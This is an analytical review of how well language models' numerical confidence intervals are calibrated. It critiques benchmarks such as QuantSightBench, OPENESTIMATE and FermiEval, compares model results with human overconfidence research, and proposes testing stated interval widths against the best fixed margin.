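In QuantSightBench, coverage also depended on the size of the answer. Most models covered more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several covered less than half. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models struggle to judge scale, which is plausible, but other causes may contribute. Small counts have few possible values, so a range from 3 to 5 includes three of the ten whole numbers from 1 to 10. Grouping questions by their true values also puts unexpectedly high results in the top group, so even a calibrated forecaster would miss somewhat more often there.

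Some intervals for large numbers missed by a very wide margin. In the top group, Gemini 3 Pro's average interval score on the log scale was 23.7. Even if half of its intervals missed, the misses would have to average about a factor of ten to produce that score. Confusing thousands with millions would cause misses this large, but slightly narrow ranges would not. Unit mistakes are weak evidence of whether the model can judge its own uncertainty, so it would help to count them separately.

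### More reasoning and more searching

Many models can use more or less computation to reason before they answer. On the news questions with background information, more reasoning raised coverage for most of the models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested. From low to high effort, coverage rose from 65.4% to 72.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 69.9% to 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 63.1% to 65.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1's coverage was highest at medium effort, at 78.4%, and fell to 76.0% at high effort.

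*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found that increasing reasoning effort didn't significantly change coverage across its nine reasoning models, although intervals became wider relative to the estimates. A wider interval can still miss the true value when the estimate is far off. If a model guesses 18% for a condition that affects 40% of people, widening its range from 14–22% to 10–26% still leaves out the true value. The comparison is biased against higher effort, because several models answered fewer questions at low effort, and the ones they answered tended to be easier.

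The two results may be compatible because extra reasoning can help a model weigh news about a question but can't recover a survey figure it never learned. Evidence from forecasting tournaments supports the first part of this explanation. In early 2026 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ran eight pairs of forecasting programs, each pair differing only in reasoning effort. The version with more reasoning scored better in all eight, although the scores cover yes-or-no questions as well as numerical ones and don't measure how often intervals contain the true value.

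Search tools have had mixed results, although looking things up should help more than thinking longer. In QuantSightBench, search gave the largest gains to GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2, two of the weaker models. Qin and Andriushchenko describe smaller improvements for the leading models, but in their own figures coverage did not improve for two of them. GPT-5.1's intervals contained the true value 76–78% of the time with background information alone and 74.6% with search. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 70–73% and 68.0%. Averaged over all models, coverage fell from about 86% when a model needed one round of searching to 65% when it needed five. As Qin and Andriushchenko point out, this probably reflects the difficulty of the questions, since models keep searching when they can't find an answer.

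Web search made estimates of population statistics worse overall in a preliminary experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, which used 25 questions from each of the four datasets. The methods section lists six models with web access, but the results and limitations cover only four. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by half for GPT-5.2, but that drop was based on only 32 questions and was not statistically significant. The paper's explanation is that search disrupts models that already know a subject well and helps those that don't. But Claude Sonnet doesn't seem to have known the subject better than GPT-5.2, since its median error on the full set of questions at the same effort was higher (80% versus 71%). A simpler explanation is that no web page contains the exact figure, so a search returns a similar one for a different age group,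 year or definition. A model that treats this figure as the answer would probably also give too narrow a range around it, but the experiment reports only errors, not coverage.

### Newer models

All of these models are now at least one generation old, but a more recent test suggests that the problem persists on a different kind of task. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave models a story, a table of simulated data and a computer to analyse it with, and asked questions such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion. The paper dates from July 2026, but its results include models released later that year. Every model's 95% intervals contained less than 95% of the true values. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score on the main exam, had intervals that contained 46%. By the same rough arithmetic as before, they would have to be about 3.2 times as wide to contain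 95%.

The true values in this benchmark are known exactly, because the researchers wrote the equations that generated the data. Unlike the earlier intervals, a 95% interval here can be computed with a standard formula, which allows for random variation in the data but not for having chosen the wrong analysis. Leban and colleagues deliberately include hidden causes and noisy measurements, so a model may well choose the wrong analysis. Low coverage may therefore reflect misplaced trust in a method more than poor judgment of what the model knows. Coverage figures from the main exam also rest on few intervals, because only 39 of its 100 tasks call for numerical estimates or predictions.

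### Forecasting tournaments

Metaculus's tournaments are the most regular source of results on new models. Programs built around language models, called bots, compete to predict future events. For a numerical question, such as one about the average US petrol price in April 2026, a bot submits a probability distribution instead of two bounds.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) compares the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters in the tournament that ran from January to April 2026. It uses a logarithmic score on which zero means a tie and positive values favour the bots. Metaculus reports that the bots averaged +3.47 on numerical questions, up from −23.2 in the second quarter of 2025, and scored slightly below the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The numerical average comes from only 21 continuous questions, and Metaculus warns against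 giving it much weight. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 across all question types, which is statistically a tie.

It is hard to infer coverage from this progress. The score compares two teams, so the bots could match the other team even if both teams' distributions were too narrow. The tournament software also rejects distributions that put almost no probability within a question's permitted range, so the bots' worst numerical forecasts are not scored, including some that would probably count as misses in a benchmark.

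The distributions also depend on much more than one model's statement, because Metaculus averages those of the ten bots. Averaging widens the result whenever the bots disagree, so the average can be reasonably calibrated even if every bot is overconfident. For example, if one bot's 90% interval is 90 to 110 and another's is 110 to 130, the average of two normal curves with those intervals has a 90% interval of about 92 to 128.

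Individual bots also combine multiple estimates. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 people who had built prizewinning bots. One builder had six bots each generate a low, a middle and a high scenario, split each scenario into three, and fitted a distribution to the resulting 54 numbers. Another added a spike to the distribution when the bot assigned very high confidence to one value. Good tournament scores show that people can use language models to build well-informed distributions, but not that a model would state one if simply asked.

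### Too narrow or empty?

Low coverage means that a model's intervals are too narrow for its errors, but it doesn't show whether the problem is inaccurate estimates or narrow intervals. In QuantSightBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide intervals and still missed 32% of the true values, while other models missed because their intervals were narrow. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same coverage, 74.6% and 75.3%, but GPT-5.1 had a clearly better interval score.

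Higher coverage doesn't show that a model's intervals carry more information about its uncertainty, because more accurate estimates also raise coverage. On the population statistics, Claude Opus 4.5's median error was about 23% of the true value and Claude Haiku 4.5's was about 91%. If errors followed a normal curve and every model added the same margin, 19% of the true value on each side of its estimate, the intervals would contain the true value about 42% of the time for Opus, 11% for Haiku and 23% for GPT-5.2. The measured figures were 42.6%, 9.5% and 20.0%. A shared fixed margin would therefore roughly reproduce the differences between the three models, and Opus's higher coverage could come entirely from its better estimates.

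But the match doesn't prove that the models use such a rule. Their intervals may instead resemble those of model A in the invented example at the start, which were too narrow throughout but still widest where the errors were largest.

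## Does the interval change with the confidence level and the wording of the request?

Researchers can check whether a model's intervals are consistent without knowing any true values, by asking the same question at several confidence levels. Intervals from a single distribution must be wider at 99% than at 80%, and the shape of the distribution determines how much wider. In a normal distribution, the 80% bounds are 1.28 standard deviations from the centre and the 99% bounds are 2.58, so the 99% interval is about twice as wide. GPT-5.1's range for Montreal was 440,000 people wide. If that was a 90% interval from a normal distribution, the matching 80% interval would be about 343,000 wide and the 99% interval about 689,000.

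The ratio of the 99% interval's width to the 80% interval's width depends on the shape of the distribution. It is 1.24 for a distribution that is flat between two limits and about 21 for the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. No symmetric distribution with a single peak has a ratio below 1.24, because its density never rises away from the peak, so each additional percentage point of probability takes up at least as much width as the one before. A model that gives equally wide intervals at 80% and 99% therefore can't be deriving them from such a distribution. The exceptions are questions where the model is practically certain or where only a few answers are possible. For example, someone who knows that a football team has eleven players should answer "11 to 11" at every level.

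The intervals should also nest, so that the 99% interval contains the 80% interval. If both are equal-tailed intervals from one distribution, their upper bounds are its 99.5% and 90% quantiles, and the first can't be lower than the second. (Statisticians call a violation quantile crossing.) *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025) quotes an older opinion that a lack of nesting is "theoretically permissible, but practically undesirable". That opinion concerns classical confidence intervals, which estimate a fixed parameter from data and only have to contain it often enough over repeated samples. Forecast intervals that aren't equal-tailed don't have to nest either. For example, the lowest 80% and the highest 90% of a distribution are both valid intervals, and neither contains the other.

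A model can easily pass these tests even if its intervals carry no real information. If one prompt covers several confidence levels, the model only has to write its numbers in the right order. Asking for each level in a separate conversation is a harder test, but answers vary between conversations, so researchers have to compare averages. Even then, a model could pass by always using ±8% for 80% intervals and ±16% for 99% intervals, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

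### Evidence by level

In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, almost 7,000 questions with numerical answers. The questions came from company financial reports (the FinQA dataset), medical exams and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They asked for intervals at five confidence levels from 60% to 95%, with several trials at each. The table gives coverage at three of these levels with the plain prompt.

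| Questions | Model | Coverage at 60% | Coverage at 80% | Coverage at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.4% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| FinQA | GPT-4o-mini | 17.0% | 18.3% | 21.1% |
| Medical | GPT-3.5-turbo | 49.4% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 60.4% | 60.6% | 60.3% |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.0% | 59.3% | 59.4% |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 68.9% | 68.1% | 67.1% |

On the medical questions, GPT-4o-mini was almost perfectly calibrated at the 60% confidence level, but its coverage fell 35 percentage points short at 95%. On MMLU, its intervals were too wide at 60% and too narrow at 95%, so whether the model counts as overconfident depends on the level the researcher requests. Step-by-step reasoning raised its MMLU coverage to about 80% at every confidence level.

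The only clear improvement was GPT-4o-mini's gain of 4 points on FinQA. Repeating the question at the same confidence level helped more. When Bahaj and colleagues took the lowest and highest bounds from three answers, average coverage on FinQA rose from 18% to 34%.

The paper puts more emphasis on the correlation between the requested level and the length of the interval, which was practically zero (between −0.009 and 0.012). This is weak evidence, because the lengths are in the units of each question. The true answers in the MMLU set average 12 billion, and a single answer of 9.8 trillion accounts for half of that. If a perfect forecaster's interval lengths were proportional to the answers and grew with the level as a normal curve requires, the correlation would still be at most about 0.014, because a few enormous intervals would account for nearly all the variation in length. The flat coverage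 is better evidence that the models ignored the level.

The prompt may also have confused the models. In the paper, it defines the lower bound as a number with "only" a 100 − *c*/2 percent chance of the answer lying below it, where *c* is the nominal level. For a 90% interval, that gives 55% instead of 5%. This contradicts the prompt's later request for an interval that the model is 90% sure of, unless the mistake is only in the paper.

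GPT-4o-mini behaved much the same way in FermiEval, with different questions and a different prompt. *LLMs are Overconfident* reports that its intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at a nominal 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so these differences could easily be chance. If the intervals had widened as a normal distribution requires, coverage would have risen from 63% at the 90% level to about 84% at the 99% level. Because FermiEval uses whole-number exponents, the 19% widening required between 90% and 95% might not show up, but it would be hard to miss the 57% widening required between 90% and 99%.

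The interval scores of the other two models in that study suggest the same thing. The score penalizes misses ten times as heavily at 99% as at 90%, so giving the same intervals at both levels would raise it slightly less than tenfold. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score rose from 31.0 to 321.9 and Grok's from 28.9 to 318.6, both more than tenfold. Unless the models' 99% intervals were more than ten times as wide as their 90% intervals, the 99% intervals missed by more on average.

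Newer models respond to the confidence level. Qin and Andriushchenko requested 80%, 90% and 95% intervals from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and all three widened their intervals as the level rose, but not enough. Coverage fell further below the nominal level at each step. The interval scores of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 unexpectedly improved at the higher levels. Even an ideal forecaster's score gets worse as the level rises, because wider intervals and heavier penalties both increase it. For a normal distribution, it goes from 3.5 standard deviations at 80% to 4.7 at 95%. The researchers may have used the same penalty factor at every level, which could explain the improvement.

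The researchers also asked for intervals without naming a level. GPT-5.4's intervals covered 75.3% of the true values when the request specified 90% and 68.2% when it named no level, and Claude Opus 4.6's covered 73.6% and 67.0%. If errors are normally distributed, naming the level widened the intervals by about 15%, but a model whose intervals cover 68% when no level is named would have to widen them by about 65% to cover 90%. Naming the level also improved the average interval score by more than a third in both models, but this is less reliable evidence, since about 15 fewer answers in the wrong unit would produce the same improvement.

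### People also ignore the level

In a study by Alpert and Raiffa, first reported in 1969, students gave 98% intervals for uncertain quantities and missed 42% of the true values. In later experiments, the requested level had little influence on people. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, report that intervals stayed about the same width over a wide range of instructions. When they asked people how sure they were of their own 90% intervals, the answer could be 50% or less, and the intervals contained the true value even less often than that. Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016), in *Do we measure overconfidence?*, found that changing the requested level did not change how confident people felt about their intervals.

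*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) compared three ways of asking people the same 42 general-knowledge questions. One group gave 95% intervals, and 43% of them contained the answer. Another group gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error, with no confidence level mentioned, and 45% of the resulting intervals contained the answer. A third group chose a scale, such as centuries or decades for a historical date, and marked one interval on it, as if a friend had asked casually. Of these intervals, 55% contained the answer, or 46% leaving out those on the coarsest scale, which always contained it. Asking for 95% intervals did not produce significantly wider intervals than either of the other methods.

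To reach 95% coverage, the typical person in the first group would have had to make every interval 17 times as wide. An estimate of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United States would then run from below zero to 740 million. The factor is so large partly because 95% coverage of 42 questions allows only two misses. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) reports a smaller shortfall, with intervals sometimes only 40% as wide as good calibration requires.

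They also found that some of the overconfidence comes from people setting their widths inconsistently, which could also be true of language models. For example, randomly halving the width of correct 90% intervals on half of the questions and widening the rest by 50% leaves the average width unchanged but lowers coverage to 79%.

But people who ignore the words "95% sure" can still give intervals that depend on what they know. If Yaniv and Foster's third group had used the same scale for every question, coverage would have ranged from 67% on the second-coarsest scale to 5% on the finest. Actual coverage stayed between 37% and 56% on all five of these scales, so people mostly chose fine scales when they knew the answer well and coarse ones when they didn't. Yaniv and Foster also report correlations of 0.71 to 0.82 between width and error, but the questions mix years with feet, and a margin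 proportional to the estimate would produce much of that correlation.

### Useful answers instead of probable ones

Yaniv and Foster had already proposed an explanation in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995). People who answer a question try to be both informative and right, and these aims conflict. In one experiment, Yaniv and Foster told participants that the United Nations had 159 members and asked which of two earlier estimates was better, 140 to 150 or 50 to 300. About 90% preferred the first, even though only the second contained the answer. If listeners reward precision, speakers will learn to give ranges that are too narrow for 90% confidence.

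On this account, a stated range is a message chosen to be helpful, not a report of two quantiles. Its width depends on the speaker's uncertainty but not on the level that the experimenter names. Low coverage is then little evidence about whether the speaker's beliefs are too confident. The explanation fits the finding that people are only about 50% sure of their own 90% intervals. It doesn't explain all of the overconfidence, because coverage in Teigen and Jørgensen's experiments was below even that 50%. Also, if the experimenter has carefully defined a 90% interval, someone who gives a conversational range instead hasn't answered the question.

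The explanation may also apply to language models. They learn from human text, which is full of the kind of ranges people give in conversation, and developers commonly train them further on people's ratings of their answers. If raters also prefer "140 to 150", this training rewards narrow ranges.

### Changing the wording

If people give narrow ranges because they want to be informative, asking for each bound separately should produce wider ones, since a single bound has no width. Soll and Klayman tested this with 80% intervals. When people gave a range, it contained the true value 39% of the time. When they separately gave a value they were 90% sure the answer was above and a value they were 90% sure it was below, coverage was 57%. If errors are normally distributed, that increase corresponds to intervals about 55% wider. Both requests ask for the same two quantiles, so one distribution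 can't account for both sets of answers.

Another explanation, from Soll and Klayman, is that someone who has to produce a low value and then a high one probably thinks of more reasons why the answer might be extreme. *Confidence interval construction and judgment accuracy* (2020) likens this to the advice to "consider the opposite". If the explanation is right, the question changes what people take into account as well as how they report it.

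Other formats also help people. Teigen and Jørgensen obtained wider intervals by asking for improbably low and high values. In a doctoral dissertation, Haran divided the whole range of possible values into bins and asked for the probability of each, which reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it.

Studies of language models usually request both bounds together, and no published study seems to compare this with requesting one bound at a time. Such a comparison would need to ensure that both bounds refer to the same quantity. For example, "Montreal" could mean the city or the much larger metropolitan area, an ambiguity noted in GPT-5.1's output. If the model gave a lower bound for the city in one conversation and an upper bound for the metropolitan area in another, the interval would be very wide and would usually contain the answer, but it would not describe any single belief.

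The order of the numbers may matter too, because each number a language model writes can depend on the ones before it. A model that starts with its point estimate can add and subtract a margin. Qin and Andriushchenko's prompt puts the lower bound first, then the median, then the upper bound, which makes this slightly harder, although a model that reasons before answering can settle on an estimate beforehand. Giving the best guess first made little difference for people in Yaniv and Foster's experiment (45% coverage against 43%). Its effect on models is an open question. Renda and colleagues have compared requests for quantiles with requests for the parameters of a distribution, which should lead to the same intervals.

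### Anchors

An irrelevant number in the prompt should change neither the position nor the width of an interval. Such numbers often shift people's estimates, an effect called anchoring. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) tests models with the standard two-step procedure. The first question is whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and the second is how many it has. Several studies have found that such anchors shift models' answers, and *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) examines how an anchor changes the probabilities of the possible outputs. These experiments mostly measure how far the answer moves, so they don't show whether the model's interval would move with it.

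Some of this movement may be reasonable, because a number in a question is often a clue. A forecaster who treats it as weak evidence should change their estimate a lot when unsure and hardly at all when confident. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports that Owusu and Feldman found roughly this pattern. Confident models could resist anchors even when they were wrong, while less confident models remained susceptible even when they were right. If stated intervals reflect the same confidence, anchors should have the largest effect on questions where the model's interval is widest, which would be easy to check.

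Bahaj and colleagues put whole intervals in their prompts, introduced with phrases such as "I vaguely remember the answer is". They meant to mislead the models, but they generated the intervals around the true answer, and GPT-4o-mini's coverage on FinQA rose from 18% to between 45% and 50%. The models used the hints, though perhaps only by copying them. On all three sets of questions, GPT-4o-mini's coverage was lower when the hint was attributed to a textbook than when it was introduced with "I think". The model may have relied less on the textbook hints, or relied on them more and copied their wrong intervals more often. Coverage stayed nearly the same at all nominal levels, as it did without hints.

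Tversky and Kahneman (1974) thought that people give narrow intervals because they anchor on their best guess and adjust too little in each direction. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) therefore tests models for anchoring by asking for 90% intervals, for example for the number of countries in OPEC. But narrow intervals alone can't confirm this explanation, because a forecaster whose whole distribution is too narrow would also give them.

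Results from a single prompt are also weak evidence about the effect of wording. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) reports an anchoring experiment run in 2,430 versions, which combined nine models with different system prompts, anchor distances, ways of presenting the anchor, questions and rules for outliers. A researcher could reach very different conclusions depending on which version they picked afterwards.

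### Ignored instruction or missing distribution?

If a model gives the same interval at every confidence level from 60% to 95%, at least one of the labels is wrong, unless the model is nearly certain of the value. This doesn't show whether the model has a distribution over possible values. Asking it in a fresh conversation how likely the true value is to fall inside its own 90% interval would help to find out.

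| Explanation | When the level rises from 80% to 99% | Probability the model gives for its own 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a distribution but ignores the level | Width stays the same | Often well below 90% |
| The model uses the level, but its distribution is too narrow | Width grows as the distribution requires | About 90% |
| The model has only a margin | Width stays the same or grows by a fixed factor | The same for easy and hard questions |

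People are less than 90% sure of their 90% intervals but still too sure, so they mostly fit the first row and partly the second. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini could fit the first or the third. Evidence for the first is that GPT-4o-mini's intervals averaged about 0.6 times the larger of their two bounds on FinQA and only about 0.3 times on MMLU, where it was more accurate. Bahaj and colleagues conclude that the models have some awareness of difficulty but can't adjust their confidence on instruction. The difference in length shows that GPT-4o-mini doesn't use one margin for everything, but a separate margin for each subject would produce the same averages.

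The models in QuantSightBench don't fit the first row, since they widened their intervals at higher levels. Their distributions may be too narrow, as *LLMs are Overconfident* proposes for its own models, or they may have learned to give a somewhat larger margin for "95%" than for "80%". Asking for more levels can't distinguish these explanations, because a learned margin that grows with the level can match the intervals of a distribution with any fixed shape. Only a comparison across questions could distinguish them, by testing whether answers with wider intervals also have larger errors.

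## Does the width say anything that the point estimate does not?

If a model adds a margin of error out of habit, it should often give the same width. GPT-4o did so in a test that Yue Gong and Raul Castro Fernandez reported in June 2025, in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*. They gave the model descriptions of two columns from a real dataset, such as a car's horsepower and its acceleration time. They asked it to predict the correlation between them, which lies between −1 and 1, and to state its uncertainty as a standard deviation. The model gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 1,552 of the 2,096 pairs (74%), which corresponds to a 95% interval reaching about 0.2 to either side of the estimate. Only 49.1% of the model's 95% intervals contained the true correlation.

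GPT-4o mostly gave one fixed number for its uncertainty, but its point estimates changed with the pair and with new evidence. When the prompt asked for the correlation alone, the model got the sign right for 78.8% of the pairs. Gong and Castro Fernandez also took 84 pairs whose sign it had predicted correctly and described an imaginary world in which the relationship would run the other way. The estimate changed sign for 80 of them.

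The same default appeared in the test without context mentioned earlier, where GPT-4o gave 0.1 for 46 of 50 pairs. The column names were random strings such as "abc123", and the model predicted a correlation of exactly zero every time. Zero is a sensible estimate for someone who knows nothing about the two columns, but 0.1 implies a 95% probability that the correlation is between −0.2 and 0.2. That is a bold claim, because strong correlations were so common in the public datasets behind most of the pairs that the researchers had to balance their sample.

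The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4o stated how much a correlation would vary between samples of 100 cases, when they wanted to know how unsure it was about the correlation itself. If two variables are unrelated, chance alone makes the correlation measured on *n* cases scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 0.1 for 100 cases. The prompt's phrase "standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty" allows both readings.

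The evidence for this comes partly from GPT-4o's own answers. When asked what sample size it had assumed, it answered 100 in all 50 test cases, but anyone justifying 0.1 afterwards would give the same number. The standard deviation for a correlation ρ is roughly (1 − ρ²)/√(*n* − 1), which for *n* = 100 is about 0.1 only when ρ is near zero, and falls to about 0.05 at 0.7 and 0.02 at 0.9. If GPT-4o were calculating from 100 cases, it should therefore state smaller values for stronger correlations. Most of the benchmark's correlations are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so stating 0.1 for three quarters of them looks more like a default than a calculation, even allowing for GPT-4o's tendency to predict weaker correlations than the true ones.

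### A calibrated prior that is mostly padding

Gong and Castro Fernandez also built intervals without asking the model about its uncertainty. They asked GPT-4o only for the correlation and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the different numbers it could have written. With a standard smoothing rule, the 95% intervals covered 59.9% of the true values. Coverage rose to 89.2% when they placed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 around each possible number. They chose 0.4 because it worked best on 300 other pairs.

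The improvement is real, but it is little evidence of what the model knows, because nearly all of the interval's width comes from the 0.4, which is the same for every pair. Without the cutoffs at −1 and 1, the variance of the smoothed distribution is 0.4² plus the variance of the model's own probabilities. If those probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1, the total standard deviation is 0.412. If the model is twice as unsure, the total is 0.447, so doubling the model's uncertainty widens the interval by only 8%. The cutoffs also change the interval, but their effect depends mainly on where the estimate lies.

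The study has no baseline that puts one fixed width around the point estimates, but its results allow a rough comparison. On its logarithmic score, where lower is better, GPT-4o's stated distributions averaged 4.10 and the smoothed ones 0.27. A uniform distribution from −1 to 1, which contains no prediction, scored 0.69. If every stated standard deviation had been 0.1, a score of 4.10 would imply a root-mean-square error of about 0.33. A fixed standard deviation of 0.33 around the same estimates would then score about 0.31. Nearly all of the gain from smoothing could thus come from using one sensible width for every estimate.

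### A trend that padding can produce

QuantSightBench seems to show that the width of an interval does carry information about the error of the estimate. Qin and Andriushchenko plotted the width of each model's 90% intervals against the error of its estimates and found that wider intervals went with larger errors for every model. They conclude that models adjust the width to the difficulty of the question, some much better than others.

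The benchmark mixes units, so the width and the error were both divided by the true value to make questions comparable. This division can produce a trend between the two even when the width adds no information beyond the point estimate. Suppose a model always states an interval whose width is 20% of its midpoint, and four quantities each have a true value of 100.

| Midpoint | Width | Width ÷ truth | Error ÷ truth | Width ÷ midpoint |
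|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 80 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.2 |

The correlation between the third and fourth columns is 0.95, even though the model uses the same percentage margin for every estimate. An estimate that is far too high produces both a large error and a wide interval. Estimates that are too low produce narrow intervals, but their relative error can't exceed 1 for positive quantities, so they weaken the correlation much less than the high estimates strengthen it.

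Smaller errors also produce this effect. If a model always sets the interval's width to the same percentage of its estimate, and its estimates scatter around the truth with a lognormal error of about 10%, the correlation between relative width and relative error is 0.2. It rises to about 0.5 when the typical error is 30%, and to about 0.9 when it is a factor of two. Unit mistakes make it worse. An answer a thousand times too large has a relative error of 999 and, under the 20% rule, a relative width of 200, which can dominate an average over hundreds of ordinary answers.

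Another weakness of the plot is that it uses the midpoint of the interval as the point estimate, even though the prompt also asked for a median. Suppose a model gives an interval of 10 to 1,000 with a median of 100, and the true value is 100. The midpoint is 505, so the plot shows an error of about four times the true value. Wide intervals for quantities that could be ten times larger or smaller than the median will therefore look inaccurate even when the median is good.

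The trend would appear whether or not the models' widths are informative. Plotting the logarithm of the upper bound divided by the lower bound would remove the first problem, because a given percentage margin would then have the same width on every question. Using the stated median would remove the second.

### Health, finance and salaries

Renda and colleagues measured the same relationship in OPENESTIMATE, where models give probability distributions for 178 questions: 74 about an American health survey, 61 about companies and 43 about salaries. They combined up to three conditions at random to make recall unlikely. For example, a model might have to estimate the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above some threshold.

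The point estimates were useful but rough. The researchers compared OpenAI's o4-mini with the average of five records drawn at random from the relevant group. The model was closer to the truth on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the company questions and 37% of the salary questions. Against the average of 30 records, it was closer on 38%, 51% and 9%.

The researchers then combined o4-mini's distributions with the sampled records, using the stated width to weight the model's estimate. With five records, the combination was more accurate than the records alone on about 70% of the questions in all three domains. With 30 records, it was still more accurate on 71% of the salary questions, although the model's own estimate was almost always less accurate than the records. The stated widths were evidently large enough to keep poor salary estimates from making the combination much less accurate.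 But the comparison can't show that the widths varied usefully between questions, since one fixed width of a suitable size might have worked just as well.

Renda and colleagues ranked each model's answers by stated standard deviation and by error, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. Stated uncertainty was a good guide to error for health, but not for salaries or companies. The agreement varied more between domains than between models.

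Differences in units could also explain this pattern. The salary questions all concern one quantity and the company questions four, but the health questions cover fourteen, including body weight, cholesterol and the share of people with a disease. Average cholesterol is around 190 milligrams per decilitre, while the share of people with diabetes is a number like 0.12, so both the stated standard deviation and the error will be larger numbers for cholesterol. Ranking the raw figures would then give a strong correlation even if a model set every standard deviation to 10% of its estimate. The paper's description of the ranking mentions no rescaling. If there was none, the domain with the most varied units would show the strongest correlation even if the widths carried no information about accuracy, and the health questions did show the strongest. The salary questions don't have this problem,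 and their widths were a poor guide to the error.

The wording of the prompt may have encouraged models to use a default width for companies. In one version, models had to give a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale for skewed quantities such as funding. That version listed 0.2 to 1.0 as typical values and used 0.3 and 0.5 in worked examples. A model that copied 0.3 into every answer would be following a padding rule, since it would multiply and divide every estimate by the same factor. Counting how often the answers were exactly 0.3 or 0.5 would show whether this happened.

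The researchers asked o4-mini and GPT-4o for the parameters of a distribution, five quantiles, or a mean and standard deviation. The choice of format had no clear effect on accuracy, calibration or the average stated uncertainty, and neither did the system prompt, the temperature (which controls how random the output is) or the amount of reasoning. This doesn't show whether the widths reflect the model's uncertainty or just a habitual margin, because either should stay the same when the format changes. The averages could also stay the same while the widths on individual questions changed.

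### A test against the best fixed margin

A sounder test compares the stated intervals with the padded baseline directly, and it takes four steps.

1. Split the questions at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the single margin that gives the best average interval score when it is put around every point estimate. This is the padded baseline.
3. On the same half, find the single factor by which to multiply all the stated widths to get the best score.
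4. On the second half, compare the two sets of intervals question by question.

Step 3 is needed because models are overconfident. Without it, a model whose widths follow its errors closely but are all too small could score worse than a fixed margin. The step also leaves the model's widths and the fixed margin with one adjustable number each, so neither has an advantage in flexibility.

In this invented example, a model gives 80% intervals for twelve questions, and its point estimate is always 100. For the first six questions, its stated margins are 2, 2, 5, 5, 15 and 15, and its errors are 5, 1, 4, 8, 12 and 30. The penalty factor 2/α is 10 for 80% intervals. The best fixed margin for these six questions is 12, which gives an average score of 54. Multiplying the stated margins by the best factor, 2, gives an average score of 31. The real comparison is on the last six questions, because neither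 the fixed margin nor the factor was fitted to them.

| Error of the estimate | Stated margin | Stated margin doubled | Fixed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, hit | 4, hit | 12, hit |
| 3 | 2, miss | 4, hit | 12, hit |
| 7 | 5, miss | 10, hit | 12, hit |
| 11 | 5, miss | 10, miss | 12, hit |
| 25 | 15, miss | 30, hit | 12, miss |
| 9 | 15, hit | 30, hit | 12, hit |
| **Coverage** | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
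| **Average interval score** | 46.3 | 31.0 | 45.7 |

The model's stated intervals score slightly worse than the fixed margin, and their coverage is poor. Doubling their width gives them the same coverage as the fixed margin and a score about a third lower, where lower is better. The average doubled margin is wider than the fixed margin of 12, so the gain comes from the intervals being wider where the errors are large.

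A further check is to shuffle the same doubled margins among the questions. Assigning them to the wrong questions, with 30 for the first two and 4 for the last two, would give an average score of 74.3. Many random shuffles show what score to expect from widths that vary but carry no information. Such widths usually score worse than a fixed margin, so a model can also fail the test by varying its widths at random.

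On a benchmark with mixed units, the same steps work on the logarithmic scale. The fixed margin becomes a fixed factor, and dividing and multiplying each estimate by it gives the bounds. Doubling a width means squaring the ratio of each bound to the estimate, so an interval from 80 to 125 around 100 becomes 64 to 156.

The baseline should also be the best available padding rule. Small counts usually have larger percentage errors than populations of millions, so the margin should vary with the size of the estimate. If the estimates tend to be too low, the rule should use different lower and upper margins, and the stated intervals should be allowed the same adjustment. A stricter baseline fits a separate margin for each subject. If a model's intervals beat a margin fitted to all subjects together but not the subject margins, their widths reflect that sports results, for example, are harder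 to predict than train timetables, but not which sports results are hard to predict.

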